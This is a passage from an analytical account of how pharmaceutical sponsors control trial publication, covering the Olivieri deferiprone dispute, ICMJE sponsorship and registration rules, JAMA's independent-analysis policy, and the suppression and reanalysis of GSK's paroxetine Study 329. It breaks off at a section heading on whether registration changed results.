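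The CAUT committee came to the opposite conclusion about Olivieri. CAUT was not a neutral sponsor either, since it was supporting her by 1999. But the committee's members worked unpaid and made CAUT stay out of the case until they had finished. They also had two years and far more documents to work with.

The two inquiries disagreed mainly about whether the patients were still in a trial in early 1997. If they were, Olivieri had to report the new risk to the ethics board. Naimark believed that Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship and that the research had continued. He relied on the board's new chair, Aideen Moore, who thought the long-term trial was still running. He could also cite a letter in which Olivieri explained that the ethics boards had not been told sooner only because the lawyers wanted Apotex told first. In it, she seems to accept that the boards should have been told. The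 CAUT committee pointed to the notices of termination, which the ethics board had stamped as received on 1 August 1996. It found that under emergency release Olivieri had to inform the patients, the manufacturer and the regulator, and that she had informed all three.

The documents favour the CAUT committee, whose members were Thompson, Baird and Downie. Naimark and two colleagues defended their review in December 2001, but the committee's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) notes that Naimark's group admitted in its reply to not knowing about the 1995 contract for the long-term trial. The committee was defending its own work, but other bodies had by then looked at parts of it.

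The most important was the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates the province's doctors. The hospital had asked it to examine whether Olivieri had kept patients on the drug too long, ordered unnecessary liver biopsies and failed to inform colleagues. In December 2001 the college, advised by an independent expert panel, found that "no action is warranted" and called the advice to have biopsies commendable. The university's dean dismissed the matching complaints in January 2002, but this is little additional evidence because he had decided beforehand to follow the college's decision.

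Koren, an important witness against Olivieri in the Naimark review, lost much of his credibility. He had sent anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, and lied for months about sending them until DNA evidence identified him. The hospital and university disciplined him in April 2000, and a provincial appeal board later called his conduct "inexcusable" and sent the matter to the college's discipline committee.

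Some observers doubted Olivieri's account. The Tyee (2005) interviewed Miriam Shuchman, a psychiatrist and journalist who was among the first to report the case. Shuchman originally saw it as a company unethically pushing around a respected scientist, but later wrote a book that was much more critical of Olivieri.

### Was Olivieri right about the drug?

The first finding, that deferiprone lost its effect in many patients, had independent support. An English group led by Victor Hoffbrand and Beatrix Wonke reported at the same December 1996 meeting that long-term treatment kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of its patients. An expert panel convened by Apotex preferred the company's interpretation, although two of its four members later publicly questioned that conclusion. The panel also urged Apotex to restart the Toronto trials, but the company refused.

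The evidence that deferiprone harmed the liver was weaker. In the 1998 paper, fibrosis had progressed in five of 14 patients on deferiprone and in none of 12 on deferoxamine. The groups were small and not randomized. Most of the patients on deferiprone had failed to keep up with deferoxamine, so they may have differed in other ways. Cameron had considered and rejected hepatitis C and iron itself as explanations. Even so, the report to regulators called the link probable and said it "cannot be classified as definite".

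Staff at the Canadian regulator were not persuaded. One official objected in 1997 that the long-term trial had no comparison group on deferoxamine, and in 1998 two staff scientists judged the data "insufficient and of questionable validity for regulatory purposes". The CAUT committee replied that the randomised trial would have supplied such a comparison if Apotex had not stopped it. That is a good reason to blame Apotex, but the long-term trial still lacked a comparison group. In a 2002 paper in *Blood*, Ian Wanless and colleagues compared earlier and later biopsies from 56 patients on deferiprone and found no sign that the drug had made fibrosis worse.

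India licensed deferiprone in 1994, Europe approved it conditionally in 1999 and fully in 2002, and the United States gave it full approval in 2011, according to *Polymeric nanocarriers for the treatment of systemic iron overload*, a review of chelators. Apotex had presented the international safety trial as the pivotal study in its 1998 applications. That trial lasted a year and tracked iron mainly through ferritin, a blood protein that is a less reliable guide than liver iron. Olivieri challenged the 1999 European licence in court, arguing that Apotex had misrepresented the data.

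The FDA approved deferiprone for patients in whom earlier chelation had not worked well enough, but that does not show that the 1996 warning was wrong. A drug can fail many patients and still be worth having for others, particularly those who cannot take the alternative. Olivieri has not changed her mind. The 2019 study reviewed patients on deferiprone and deferasirox, a newer oral chelator. It notes that deferasirox was approved as a first-line treatment after randomised trials showed it was no worse than deferoxamine, whereas a randomised trial indicated that deferiprone was inadequate. The study is retrospective and comes from a single centre, so it cannot settle the question.

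### The duty to warn

The delay to Dong's Synthroid paper cost patients and insurers money, but none of the women in the trial needed the result to stay safe. In Toronto, Apotex wanted to keep patients who were taking the drug uninformed. They had agreed to take part based on what the investigators knew at the time, and they needed to be able to reconsider when that changed. Schafer (2020), writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, stresses that Olivieri saw disclosure as a professional duty and that the hospital's ethics board had independently reached the same view.

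Daniel Soberman, a former dean of law at Queen's University, gave the CAUT committee an opinion on how this duty affects the 1993 clause. He wrote that the clause was "illegal and void" where it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a material risk. The doctor would have to show only that the concern was reasonable, not that the risk was real. A sponsor can nearly always find grounds to dispute an early warning, so a duty that began only when the science was settled would come too late for the people in the trial. Soberman's opinion was not a ruling, and the hospital's own lawyers had advised in 1997 that the clause was probably enforceable on its face, depending on public policy concerns that they did not explore. Apotex did not sue over the disclosures while it was threatening to. Its first claim was a counterclaim over public statements, made in 2000 after Olivieri had sued the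 company for defamation.

Apotex's argument has some merit, because false alarms can do harm. Patients who had already given up deferoxamine might have stopped taking deferiprone too, and untreated iron overload is fatal. But Apotex wanted the patients to be told only that the trials were closing. It could instead have given its own interpretation of the data to the patients and the ethics board. The patients could have been told that experts disagreed, and Olivieri had offered to pass the company's letters to the board.

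The duty to warn is strongest towards the patients, and Canadian law also required reports of adverse reactions to the regulator. The duty applies less directly to the wider scientific community. But patients in England, Switzerland and India were taking deferiprone, and Olivieri had no legal obligation to inform their doctors. The Canadian regulator would not promise to pass the warning on, so publication was the only dependable way to reach those patients.

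## The medical journal editors' rule of 2001 on sponsor control

Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri both signed consent clauses before they had any results, and learned only later how sponsors could use them. In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group that sets common rules for papers submitted to medical journals, tried to change the contracts that sponsors could expect investigators to sign. It published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, and a new section on publication ethics for its rules. The editors of JAMA, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and eight other journals signed the editorial.

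The editors worried that investigators were losing bargaining power. Companies were moving their trials from universities to contract research organisations, which worked for less money and with less fuss. In 2000 these firms received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States. An investigator who refused a bad contract knew that the company would find someone else to accept it. The editors cited Drummond Rennie's account of the Synthroid dispute and a more recent trial of Remune, an experimental AIDS vaccine whose maker had fought the investigators over their paper.

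### What the editors adopted

Authors now had to describe the sponsor's part in designing the study, in collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, in writing the report and in deciding to submit it. If the sponsor had no part, they had to say so. When the sponsor had a financial interest in the outcome, an editor could also ask authors to sign a statement that they had "full access to all of the data" and took complete responsibility for the data and the analysis.

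The editors backed these disclosures by saying they would not review or publish studies run under conditions that allowed the sponsor "to have sole control of the data or to withhold publication". They accepted that a sponsor should have a fixed period, for example 30 to 60 days, to read a manuscript and file for patents, but it could not obstruct publication of the full results, including results that hurt its product. They advised investigators to negotiate contracts that gave them a substantial say in the trial's design, access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis and the right to publish. They held government sponsors to the same standard, since a government may also want to suppress a study that contradicts its policy.

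The editorial was firmer than the rule printed below it. In the editorial, the editors "will not" consider a study under a sponsor's control, but in the rule they "may choose not to". The editorial also describes a signed statement in which the author confirms that they controlled the decision to publish, while the model statement in the rule covers only access to the data and responsibility for them. An author whose sponsor held a veto but did not use it could therefore sign the model statement truthfully.

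### Why a company might comply

Editors have no contract with a sponsor and no legal power over it. They can only refuse a paper, but this matters to a company because a favourable trial in a leading journal helps to sell a drug. The company has to settle the contract before it knows the results. If it is confident in its drug, it may well give up a veto over publication to keep its chance of a prominent paper, even though a bad result could then come out. The rule also helps the investigator in the negotiation, who can now reply that a veto clause would make the paper unpublishable. As long as the leading journals act together, a rival hospital that accepts the clause cannot get the trial into one of them either.

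The threat of refusal is much weaker against a company that already wants to suppress a result, since the company loses nothing when a journal turns the paper away. Strictly applied, the rule would even have helped the makers of Synthroid, because Dong's contract contained a veto and JAMA would have had to refuse the paper. The editors would presumably have published it anyway, which the words "may choose" allow. But because refusing a paper can help a sponsor suppress it, the rule has to work before anyone signs a contract.

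Journals also depend on the companies they try to discipline. In 2005 and 2006, 78% of the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had industry funding. A journal that enforces the rule strictly may lose industry-funded papers to one that doesn't. More than 500 journals used ICMJE's guidelines in 2002, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers' Independence*, but most of them are not members of the committee. ICMJE encourages outside journals to follow its rules but concedes that it "has no authority to monitor or enforce" whether they do. In May 2025 it stopped publishing a list of the journals that claim to follow them.

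### What ICMJE asks for now

ICMJE has revised its rules many times since 2001. The April 2025 version, *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), tells authors to avoid agreements with sponsors "that interfere with authors' access to all of the study's data" or with their ability to analyse the data and to "prepare and publish manuscripts independently when and where they choose". This applies to non-profit sponsors as well as companies.

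Authors must now disclose more than they did in 2001. They must report any restrictions on submitting the paper for publication and explain whether they had access to the data, how much, and whether it continues. But the section on sponsors no longer contains the sentence about refusing an article when a sponsor has asserted control over publication. The 2001 rule encouraged editors to review protocols and contracts before accepting a study. Under the 2025 version, authors instead "may be required to provide the journal with the agreements in confidence".

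ICMJE tightened the wording again in January 2026, in an update whose subjects included sponsor agreements and academic freedom (ICMJE, 2026). In the annotated copy, "must" replaces a deleted word next to a reference to a new section on data access, so apparently authors now must avoid restrictive agreements, where before they only should. Under the new section, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics and company staff write a paper together, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements should expressly provide for this access, and editors may ask which authors had it. These provisions are aimed at papers whose academic authors receive a finished analysis from the company, but they do not require any academic to take part in the analysis.

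ICMJE's authorship criteria deal with another means of control, the paper that a company's writer drafts for academics to put their names to. An author must meet four conditions:

1. a substantial contribution to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
2. drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
3. final approval of the published version
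4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work

These criteria exclude a professor who only lends a famous name, but they still allow the company to write the paper. An investigator who recruited many of the patients, commented seriously on the company's draft, approved it and accepted responsibility for it would meet all four. The third criterion lets authors refuse to put their names to a paper, but it gives them no power to publish one over the sponsor's objection.

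### JAMA's independent statistician

The 2001 rule had asked an author to vouch for the analysis. In July 2005, JAMA went further than the other journals and required "an independent data analysis" when a company had both sponsored and analysed a study. Statisticians at an academic institution had to do this analysis, with access to the raw data, according to the instructions quoted in *Response to 'Conflicts of interest and independent data analysis in industry-funded studies'* (Molenberghs, Imrey and Drake, 2005). Several prominent trials had turned out to have unreliable data, inappropriate analyses or incomplete reports of their main findings.

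JAMA's editor, Catherine DeAngelis, defended the policy mainly as a way to hold someone accountable. She told American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned an analysis, the editor could ask the dean of the statistician's institution for a review. The journal could then correct or withdraw the article, and the dean could deal with the statistician. If the statistician worked for a company, the editor would have to take the complaint to the company.

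EFSPI, the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, took offence at JAMA's policy. It replied that companies checked their data and fixed their analysis plans in advance, and that their quality controls compared favourably with those of academic research. It suggested that journals use professional statisticians as peer reviewers instead. In *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, Kenneth Rothman and Stephen Evans called the policy inequitable because JAMA would refuse a paper from company authors until they had paid for an academic analysis. Rothman worked for a research company, RTI Health Solutions, but Evans was a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, so the complaint did not come only from industry.

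EFSPI had a point about competence, since a university post does not make someone a better statistician. But in the trials that had worried JAMA's editors, the problem was often what companies chose to report, and good internal quality controls do not prevent selective reporting. The policy had a different weakness, which was that the company could still choose and pay the academic who did the analysis, so the analyst was not financially independent of it.

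When JAMA introduced the policy, there were rumours that some companies would boycott it. JAMA published significantly fewer industry-funded trials in the three years after July 2005 than in the three years before. No other major publisher copied the requirement. According to Applied Clinical Trials, ICMJE was voting in 2010 on whether to extend statistical review before publication to all its member journals. The extension was not adopted.

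DeAngelis's successor, Howard Bauchner, dropped the policy on 20 June 2013. In an editorial, he explained that standards for reporting trials had advanced over the previous decade (American Medical News, 2013) and argued that more data sharing had made it easier for reviewers and editors to judge a study (Policy & Medicine, *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials*, 2013). JAMA kept the right to ask for a trial's entire data set. Those may have been good reasons, but JAMA had also spent eight years enforcing a demand that its competitors did not make.

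### Contract rules at universities and hospitals

A journal can only threaten to refuse a paper, but the university or hospital signs the contract and can refuse a clause that lets the sponsor veto publication. UCSF already had a rule against such clauses when Dong signed one, but the rule did not help her without the university's support.

UCSF supported its researchers better in the dispute over Remune than it had supported Dong five years earlier. The investigators had negative findings and refused to let the manufacturer, Immune Response, insert its own statistical analyses into their paper. The company withheld some of the data, demanded that they not publish and took legal action for $7 million. The investigators published anyway. The legal fight ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

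In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted common rules for trial contracts. These rules bar clauses that prevent investigators from warning patients about risks. The journal editors' rule protects the publication of papers but does not cover such warnings. Olivieri's patients needed to know about the risks of deferiprone long before a paper could appear.

Companies have also accepted some limits. Good Publication Practice, a guideline for company-sponsored research, recommends at most 30 days for the sponsor's review, according to a summary by Springer Healthcare. Thirty days is the shorter of the two periods the editors gave as examples in 2001.

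After the rule, Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiated trial contracts at 107 American medical schools, publishing the results in May 2005. American Medical News (2005) reports that 93% considered it impermissible to let a sponsor stop the results from being published, 89% thought it wrong to let a sponsor revise the investigator's manuscript, and 96% would accept a sponsor's review for a limited time. The schools agreed with the editors on those basic points. Their standards varied on certain other restrictive clauses, according to Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*.

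These answers describe what administrators thought they should sign, which may differ from what they signed. In the same survey, 60% felt pressure in the market for research funding, including pressure to compromise on contract language. Mello warned that without common standards, the least scrupulous institutions could win the most money. Administrators also could not count on researchers to hold out for better terms. In a later survey about similar clauses, a relatively large share of clinical investigators would accept ones that gave the sponsor considerable control over how results were released.

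A standard contract would reduce this competition, because a company could not get better terms by going to another university. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen publication, called on the Association of American Medical Colleges to draft one. The idea's weak point is that a contract for universities would not bind contract research organisations.

### Contracts before and after the rule

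Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University ran the study most often treated as a test of the rule. From November 2001 to January 2002, they interviewed officials at 108 of the association's 122 US medical schools about their contracts for company-sponsored trials run at several sites. The median school had signed 103 such contracts in the previous year. The researchers reported the median score across schools for each provision ICMJE wanted.

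The scores were very low. Only 1% of contracts guaranteed the main paper's authors access to all the trial's data, but the figure was 50% when the school coordinated the whole trial. About 40% addressed editorial control over the main paper, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication. According to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*, Schulman said that the schools felt "almost powerless" in these negotiations.

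The newspaper verdict quoted in the same article, that the guidelines had "largely been ignored", was premature. The interviews began about two months after the editorial, and the schools had signed most of the previous year's contracts before it appeared. Schulman's figures are therefore better evidence of the problem the editors were trying to solve than of how well they solved it.

Another caution is that a contract can omit a guarantee without imposing a ban. If it doesn't mention access to the full data, the sponsor is still free to grant it, and the trial's protocol may promise it. Schulman answered, in Relias Media's *Duke*, that only the contract legally binds the sponsor, so an investigator cannot rely on a promise in the protocol. The distinction between a missing guarantee and a ban also explains how Schulman and Mello could get such different results, since a school can refuse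 every contract that bans publication and still sign hundreds that do not guarantee it.

Measuring a change in sponsor control requires comparing the same kind of document from before and after 2001. The closest such comparison is from Denmark, where Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared 44 industry trial protocols approved by ethics committees in 1994 and 1995 with 44 from 2004. Later studies can be used to extend the comparison roughly.

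| Approved | Sample | Restricted publication | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95, before the rule | 44 Danish industry trials | 40 (91%) | Gøtzsche and colleagues |
| 2000–03, before and after | 417 industry-sponsored trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada whose protocols mentioned a publication agreement | 383 (92%) | Kasenda and colleagues |
| 2004, after the rule | 44 Danish industry trials | 41 (93%) | Gøtzsche and colleagues |
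| 2012–13, after the rule | 32 Danish trials with a company as main or only sponsor | 29 (91%) | Paludan-Müller and colleagues |

The share hardly changed in almost twenty years. The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Kasenda and colleagues found no publication agreement in another 130 industry-sponsored protocols, and did not separate protocols from before September 2001 from later ones. More importantly, all of these studies count a right to review a paper as a restriction, but the editors allow review. The figures would look the same if every company had replaced its veto with a 30-day review.

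The newest study, by Paludan-Müller and colleagues, is therefore more useful for its details than for its headline figure. Some investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials, though some of those delays may have been short enough to satisfy the editors. More than a decade after the editorial, companies were still writing contracts that broke its main principle, and ethics committees were approving the trials. Without comparable detail from the 1990s, nobody can tell whether such contracts had become rarer.

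The amount of company involvement mattered more than the date. Of the ten Danish trials in which a company merely supported a non-commercial sponsor, only one had an explicit restriction on publication. Kasenda and colleagues found the same pattern. Where investigators sponsored the trial and the protocol mentioned an agreement, 64% left publication unrestricted, compared with 3% where a company was the sponsor. Whoever drafts the contract seems to influence the publication clause more than the journals do.

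### What editors can see

All of this could continue under the editors' rule because journal editors rarely see the contracts. They see a manuscript and whatever its authors disclose about the sponsor. If an author leaves out a restriction, the paper is unlikely to reveal it.

The editors answer that they do not need to read every contract, since they can demand one in confidence when they have doubts. Otherwise they rely on the author's disclosures and signature, and ICMJE considers it misconduct to deliberately omit information that its disclosure form asks for. This system works only if authors routinely disclose restrictions and have some reason to fear a check.

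Kasenda and colleagues tested the first condition by taking 268 trial protocols that described a publication agreement and comparing them with the resulting papers. Of these papers, 197 (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 papers, the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials gave the company a right to review or block the paper.

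Some of those 18 statements may have been honest. An author may not think of a short review as a constraint, and the final contract may have been less restrictive than the protocol. A contract can also be more restrictive, as in Olivieri's randomised trial, where only the contract contained a veto. An editor who asked only for the protocol would have missed the veto, so the current rule is right to mention the agreements themselves.

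Even researchers with a legal right to request documents have trouble making the terms public. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to get their Danish protocols and could not share the detailed data. Thirty of the trials restricted publication, and none of the consent documents for patients mentioned it.

A journal could close part of this gap by requiring authors to submit the contract's publication clause with every trial manuscript, which would add little work for those who already have the contract. But an editor can ask for a contract only once a manuscript arrives. If a sponsor prevents anyone from writing up a trial, the editor may never learn that it took place. ICMJE later addressed this problem by making public registration a condition of publication.

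## Paroxetine and the compulsory registration of trials

Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri both wanted to publish, so their sponsors had to stop them. Trial results can also go unpublished without any dispute, when the company files them, the investigators move on to other work, and nobody writes a paper. A better publication clause would not help then, because nobody is trying to publish, and outsiders cannot ask for the results of a trial they have never heard of. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) left two trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in depressed children and adolescents unpublished, while its sales staff received a paper on a third.

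### Three trials, one paper

The FDA approved paroxetine, which GSK sold in the United States as Paxil, only for adults. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, and in 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, nearly 900,000 of them for mood disorders, mainly depression. These figures come from the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* against GSK, filed in June 2004. A complaint presents one side of a case, and GSK denied fraud, but this one draws heavily on the company's own reports and letters.

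By July 2001 GSK had completed three trials that compared paroxetine with a placebo in young people with major depression. In Study 377 the drug did not do significantly better on any measure. In Study 701 the placebo group did better on the main measure. Study 329, which also tested an older antidepressant called imipramine, had a mixed result. A trial's plan names one or two primary outcomes, the measures used to judge whether the drug works, and usually several secondary ones. In Study 329 paroxetine failed on both primary outcomes, but by the attorney general's count it beat the placebo on three of five secondary outcomes and on one measure that the company had added to the analysis.

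The goal stated in an internal company document from 1998 was to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit the commercial damage. The document recommended a full article on Study 329 alone. That article appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for 12- to 18-year-olds. The company had presented data from Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999. But when New York sued in 2004, no journal had published either Study 377 or Study 701.

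The missing trials also mattered for safety. In its reports, GSK grouped suicidal thoughts and acts with crying and mood swings under the label "emotional lability". In Study 329 this label covered 6.5% of the patients on paroxetine and 1.1% of those on placebo (six teenagers against one). These numbers were too small to support much of a conclusion, but across all three trials certain possibly suicide-related behaviours were about twice as common on the drug. GSK later said that the risk had emerged only when it analysed its paediatric trials together. If so, doctors who could read only one of the trials could not have seen it.

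A GSK product manager sent the article to every Paxil sales representative with a memo praising the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. A notice told the representatives not to give the article to doctors, but the attorney general argued that GSK could have had no other reason for sending it. In 2001 and 2003, GSK sent doctors who asked about treating children letters that left out Study 701.

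Regulators saw the results before most doctors did. GSK sent the three reports to the FDA in 2002, when it applied to market paroxetine for obsessive-compulsive disorder in children. In June 2003 the British regulator advised doctors not to prescribe the drug to patients under 18, because suicidal behaviour was 1.5 to 3.2 times as common on paroxetine as on placebo (Kondro and Sibbald, 2004, *Canadian Medical Association Journal*). GSK then wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show a benefit in depression. According to the attorney general, it did not give American doctors the same information.

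Paroxetine belongs to a class of antidepressants called SSRIs, and other drugs in the class also had unpublished paediatric trials. Craig Whittington and colleagues found that the published trials suggested the benefits of some SSRIs outweighed the risks in depressed children. When the team added the unpublished trials, this remained true only of fluoxetine, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*.

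### The New York lawsuit

No American law then required a company to publish its trial results, so the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, arguing that it had deceived doctors by showing them the favourable evidence and concealing the rest. GSK replied that it had acted responsibly and that the 1998 memo was "inconsistent with the facts" (PBS, 2004). Within weeks it posted the paediatric results on its website. In August it settled for $2.5 million, still calling the charge unfounded and saying it wanted to avoid the cost of litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. Prescriptions for young people's mood disorders had brought GSK about $55 million in 2002 alone.

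The settlement's disclosure terms mattered more than the payment. *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that GSK had until the end of 2005 to post summaries of every trial completed since December 2000, and of older trials likely to affect a doctor's judgement. For ongoing trials of drugs already on sale, the deadline was ten months after the trial ended. GSK also promised to make reasonable efforts to avoid clauses in future contracts that limited the publication of summaries, although confidentiality agreements with other parties could still delay a posting.

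Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the new register to analyse GSK's published and unpublished trials together in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. But the settlement bound only GSK, which ran the register itself. To check that the register was complete, an outsider would have needed an independent record of the trials GSK had started.

### Study 329 reanalysed

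The published article on Study 329 did not make the trial's results clear either. Researchers who compared it with the protocol counted eight planned outcomes, slightly more than the attorney general did, and found that paroxetine did no better than placebo on any of them. The favourable results came from four measures that the company added after it first looked at the data. Another 15 measures added late showed no benefit.

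Outcome switching is reporting outcomes other than the planned ones without saying so. It misleads because a drug that does nothing still has about a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, at the usual statistical threshold. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but readers who see only the successes cannot allow for it.

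In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial from the company's data and concluded that neither paroxetine nor imipramine was effective for depression in adolescents and that both drugs increased harms. They also reclassified as suicidal some adverse events that the original report had given a milder label. Another team might have classified some events differently. The reanalysts had the original patient forms for only 34% of the 275 participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, and one member of the team, Jon Jureidini, had long campaigned against the 2001 article. The conclusion about effectiveness is more secure, since GSK had told regulators that its three trials "all failed to separate paroxetine from placebo overall".

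The original article is still in the literature. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped prepare a misleading article. The journal attached its first warning to the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The lawsuit alleged that a ghostwriter had produced the article, which the authors deny. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good or service. The journal's review was still open when Retraction Watch reported the dismissal in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

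### Comparing the regulator's files with the journals

The paroxetine case came to light through a leaked memo and a lawsuit, which gave little indication of how often companies left trials unpublished. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, found a way to measure this. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the protocols before the trials begin, so its reviewers know which outcome the company had chosen as the main one. Turner and his colleagues could therefore use the FDA's reviews as a complete list of trials and look for each one in the journals.

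Their 2008 study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published in journals, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and three appeared as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read every article would have found 48 apparently successful trials out of 51, while the FDA's reviewers had seen 38 out of 74. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion.

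To see how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, Turner's team compared effect sizes, calculated here as the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the articles overstated the benefit by about a third. If patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of eight points, the benefit would be 3.3 points according to the articles and 2.5 according to the FDA's data. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether the drugs' effectiveness was a myth built from a thousand trials. Turner's figures don't show that it was, since the drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

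The comparison also cannot show how many of the missing trials companies held back and how many authors or journals passed over.

In a 2022 follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
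|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials not judged positive that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% comes from a slightly revised count of four trials out of 37. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were published accurately. Of the other 15, seven were published accurately, six were never published, and two were published together in a single favourable article. The authors pooled the two trials and departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. Pooling alone would not have produced a significant result.

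Reporting improved, but the comparison cannot show why. Lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules all came in the same years, and the newer trials were about three times as large. Of the 30 trials in the 2022 data, the 22 listed with a register number all appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one remained unpublished. This fits the idea that public registration helped, but some of those eight were probably older trials, from a time when companies hid more.

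### Registration as a condition of publication

On 8 September 2004, two weeks after GSK's settlement, ICMJE's eleven member journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public register. The sponsor or investigators had to register the trial before or when the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. ICMJE's statement, *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004), exempted early trials that studied toxicity or how the body processes a drug.

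The editors would accept any register that was free to the public, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, electronically searchable and managed on a non-profit basis, and that had some way of checking the entries. They knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. An entry had to identify the treatment and what the trial would compare it with, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, who could take part, how many patients the trial would enrol, the main dates, the funder and a contact.

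Like the editors' 2001 rule on sponsor control, the registration rule has the most force before a company knows a trial's result. But registration still helps if the company later withholds the result, because the entry is already public and anyone can ask what happened. The rule is weaker for a trial that the company never expects to publish in a journal that follows it.

Companies could object that registration reveals their research plans to competitors. The editors answered that greater public confidence would outweigh this disadvantage, but gave no evidence. In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), they partly conceded the point. Trials meant to change medical practice had to be registered. For exploratory trials, each editor would decide case by case for the next two years, because registration might slow innovation. An author who had not registered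 an exploratory trial would have to convince the editor that there was a good reason.

The 2005 update was also meant to stop companies from filing uninformative entries. Some had entered "investigational drug" where the register asked for the drug's name, so a search for the drug would not find the entry. The editors adopted a list of 20 required items from the World Health Organization, including when the trial would measure each outcome, such as blood pressure at 12 months. They would treat a registration as inadequate if any field was blank or uninformative.

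Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov increased by 73%, from about 13,000 to about 23,000. The deadline most likely caused this sudden rise, though it also brought in many trials that were already running. The editors allowed late registration for trials that had begun before July 2005. Member journals would accept later trials only if they were registered before the first patient enrolled, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*. The current rule, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires registration by the time the first patient consents, and the date that counts is the day the register received the entry.

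### Missing and late entries

Journals did not enforce the rule consistently. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues reported in JAMA that only 147 of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology (46%) had been registered before they ended, with a clearly stated primary outcome. Another 89 were not registered. Mathieu's standard was more lenient than the ICMJE's because it accepted trials registered after enrolment had begun.

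*Registration of published randomized trials*, a 2018 review that combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some of the unregistered trials had started before the rule. But in eight studies of trials that enrolled patients only after 2005, 622 of 938 trials were registered, so about a third were not.

Many trials are also still registered late. In a 2020 BMJ study of randomised trials published in 2018, Mustafa Al-Durra and colleagues found that only 42% of the 7,218 registered trials they checked had been registered before enrolling patients. Someone who waits for the results before registering can list only the outcomes that turned out well, or leave a failed trial unregistered. A late entry may look as good as an early one unless the reader checks the dates.

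Some publishers openly accept late registration. Under Dove Medical Press' *Clinical trials* policy, authors should register a trial before recruitment, but journals may consider one registered at any time before the data analysis. This is a reasonable compromise for an honest mistake in a blinded trial, because the researchers may not yet know which treatment did better. But it does not help readers learn about trials that a sponsor abandoned before the analysis.

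### Did registration change the results?

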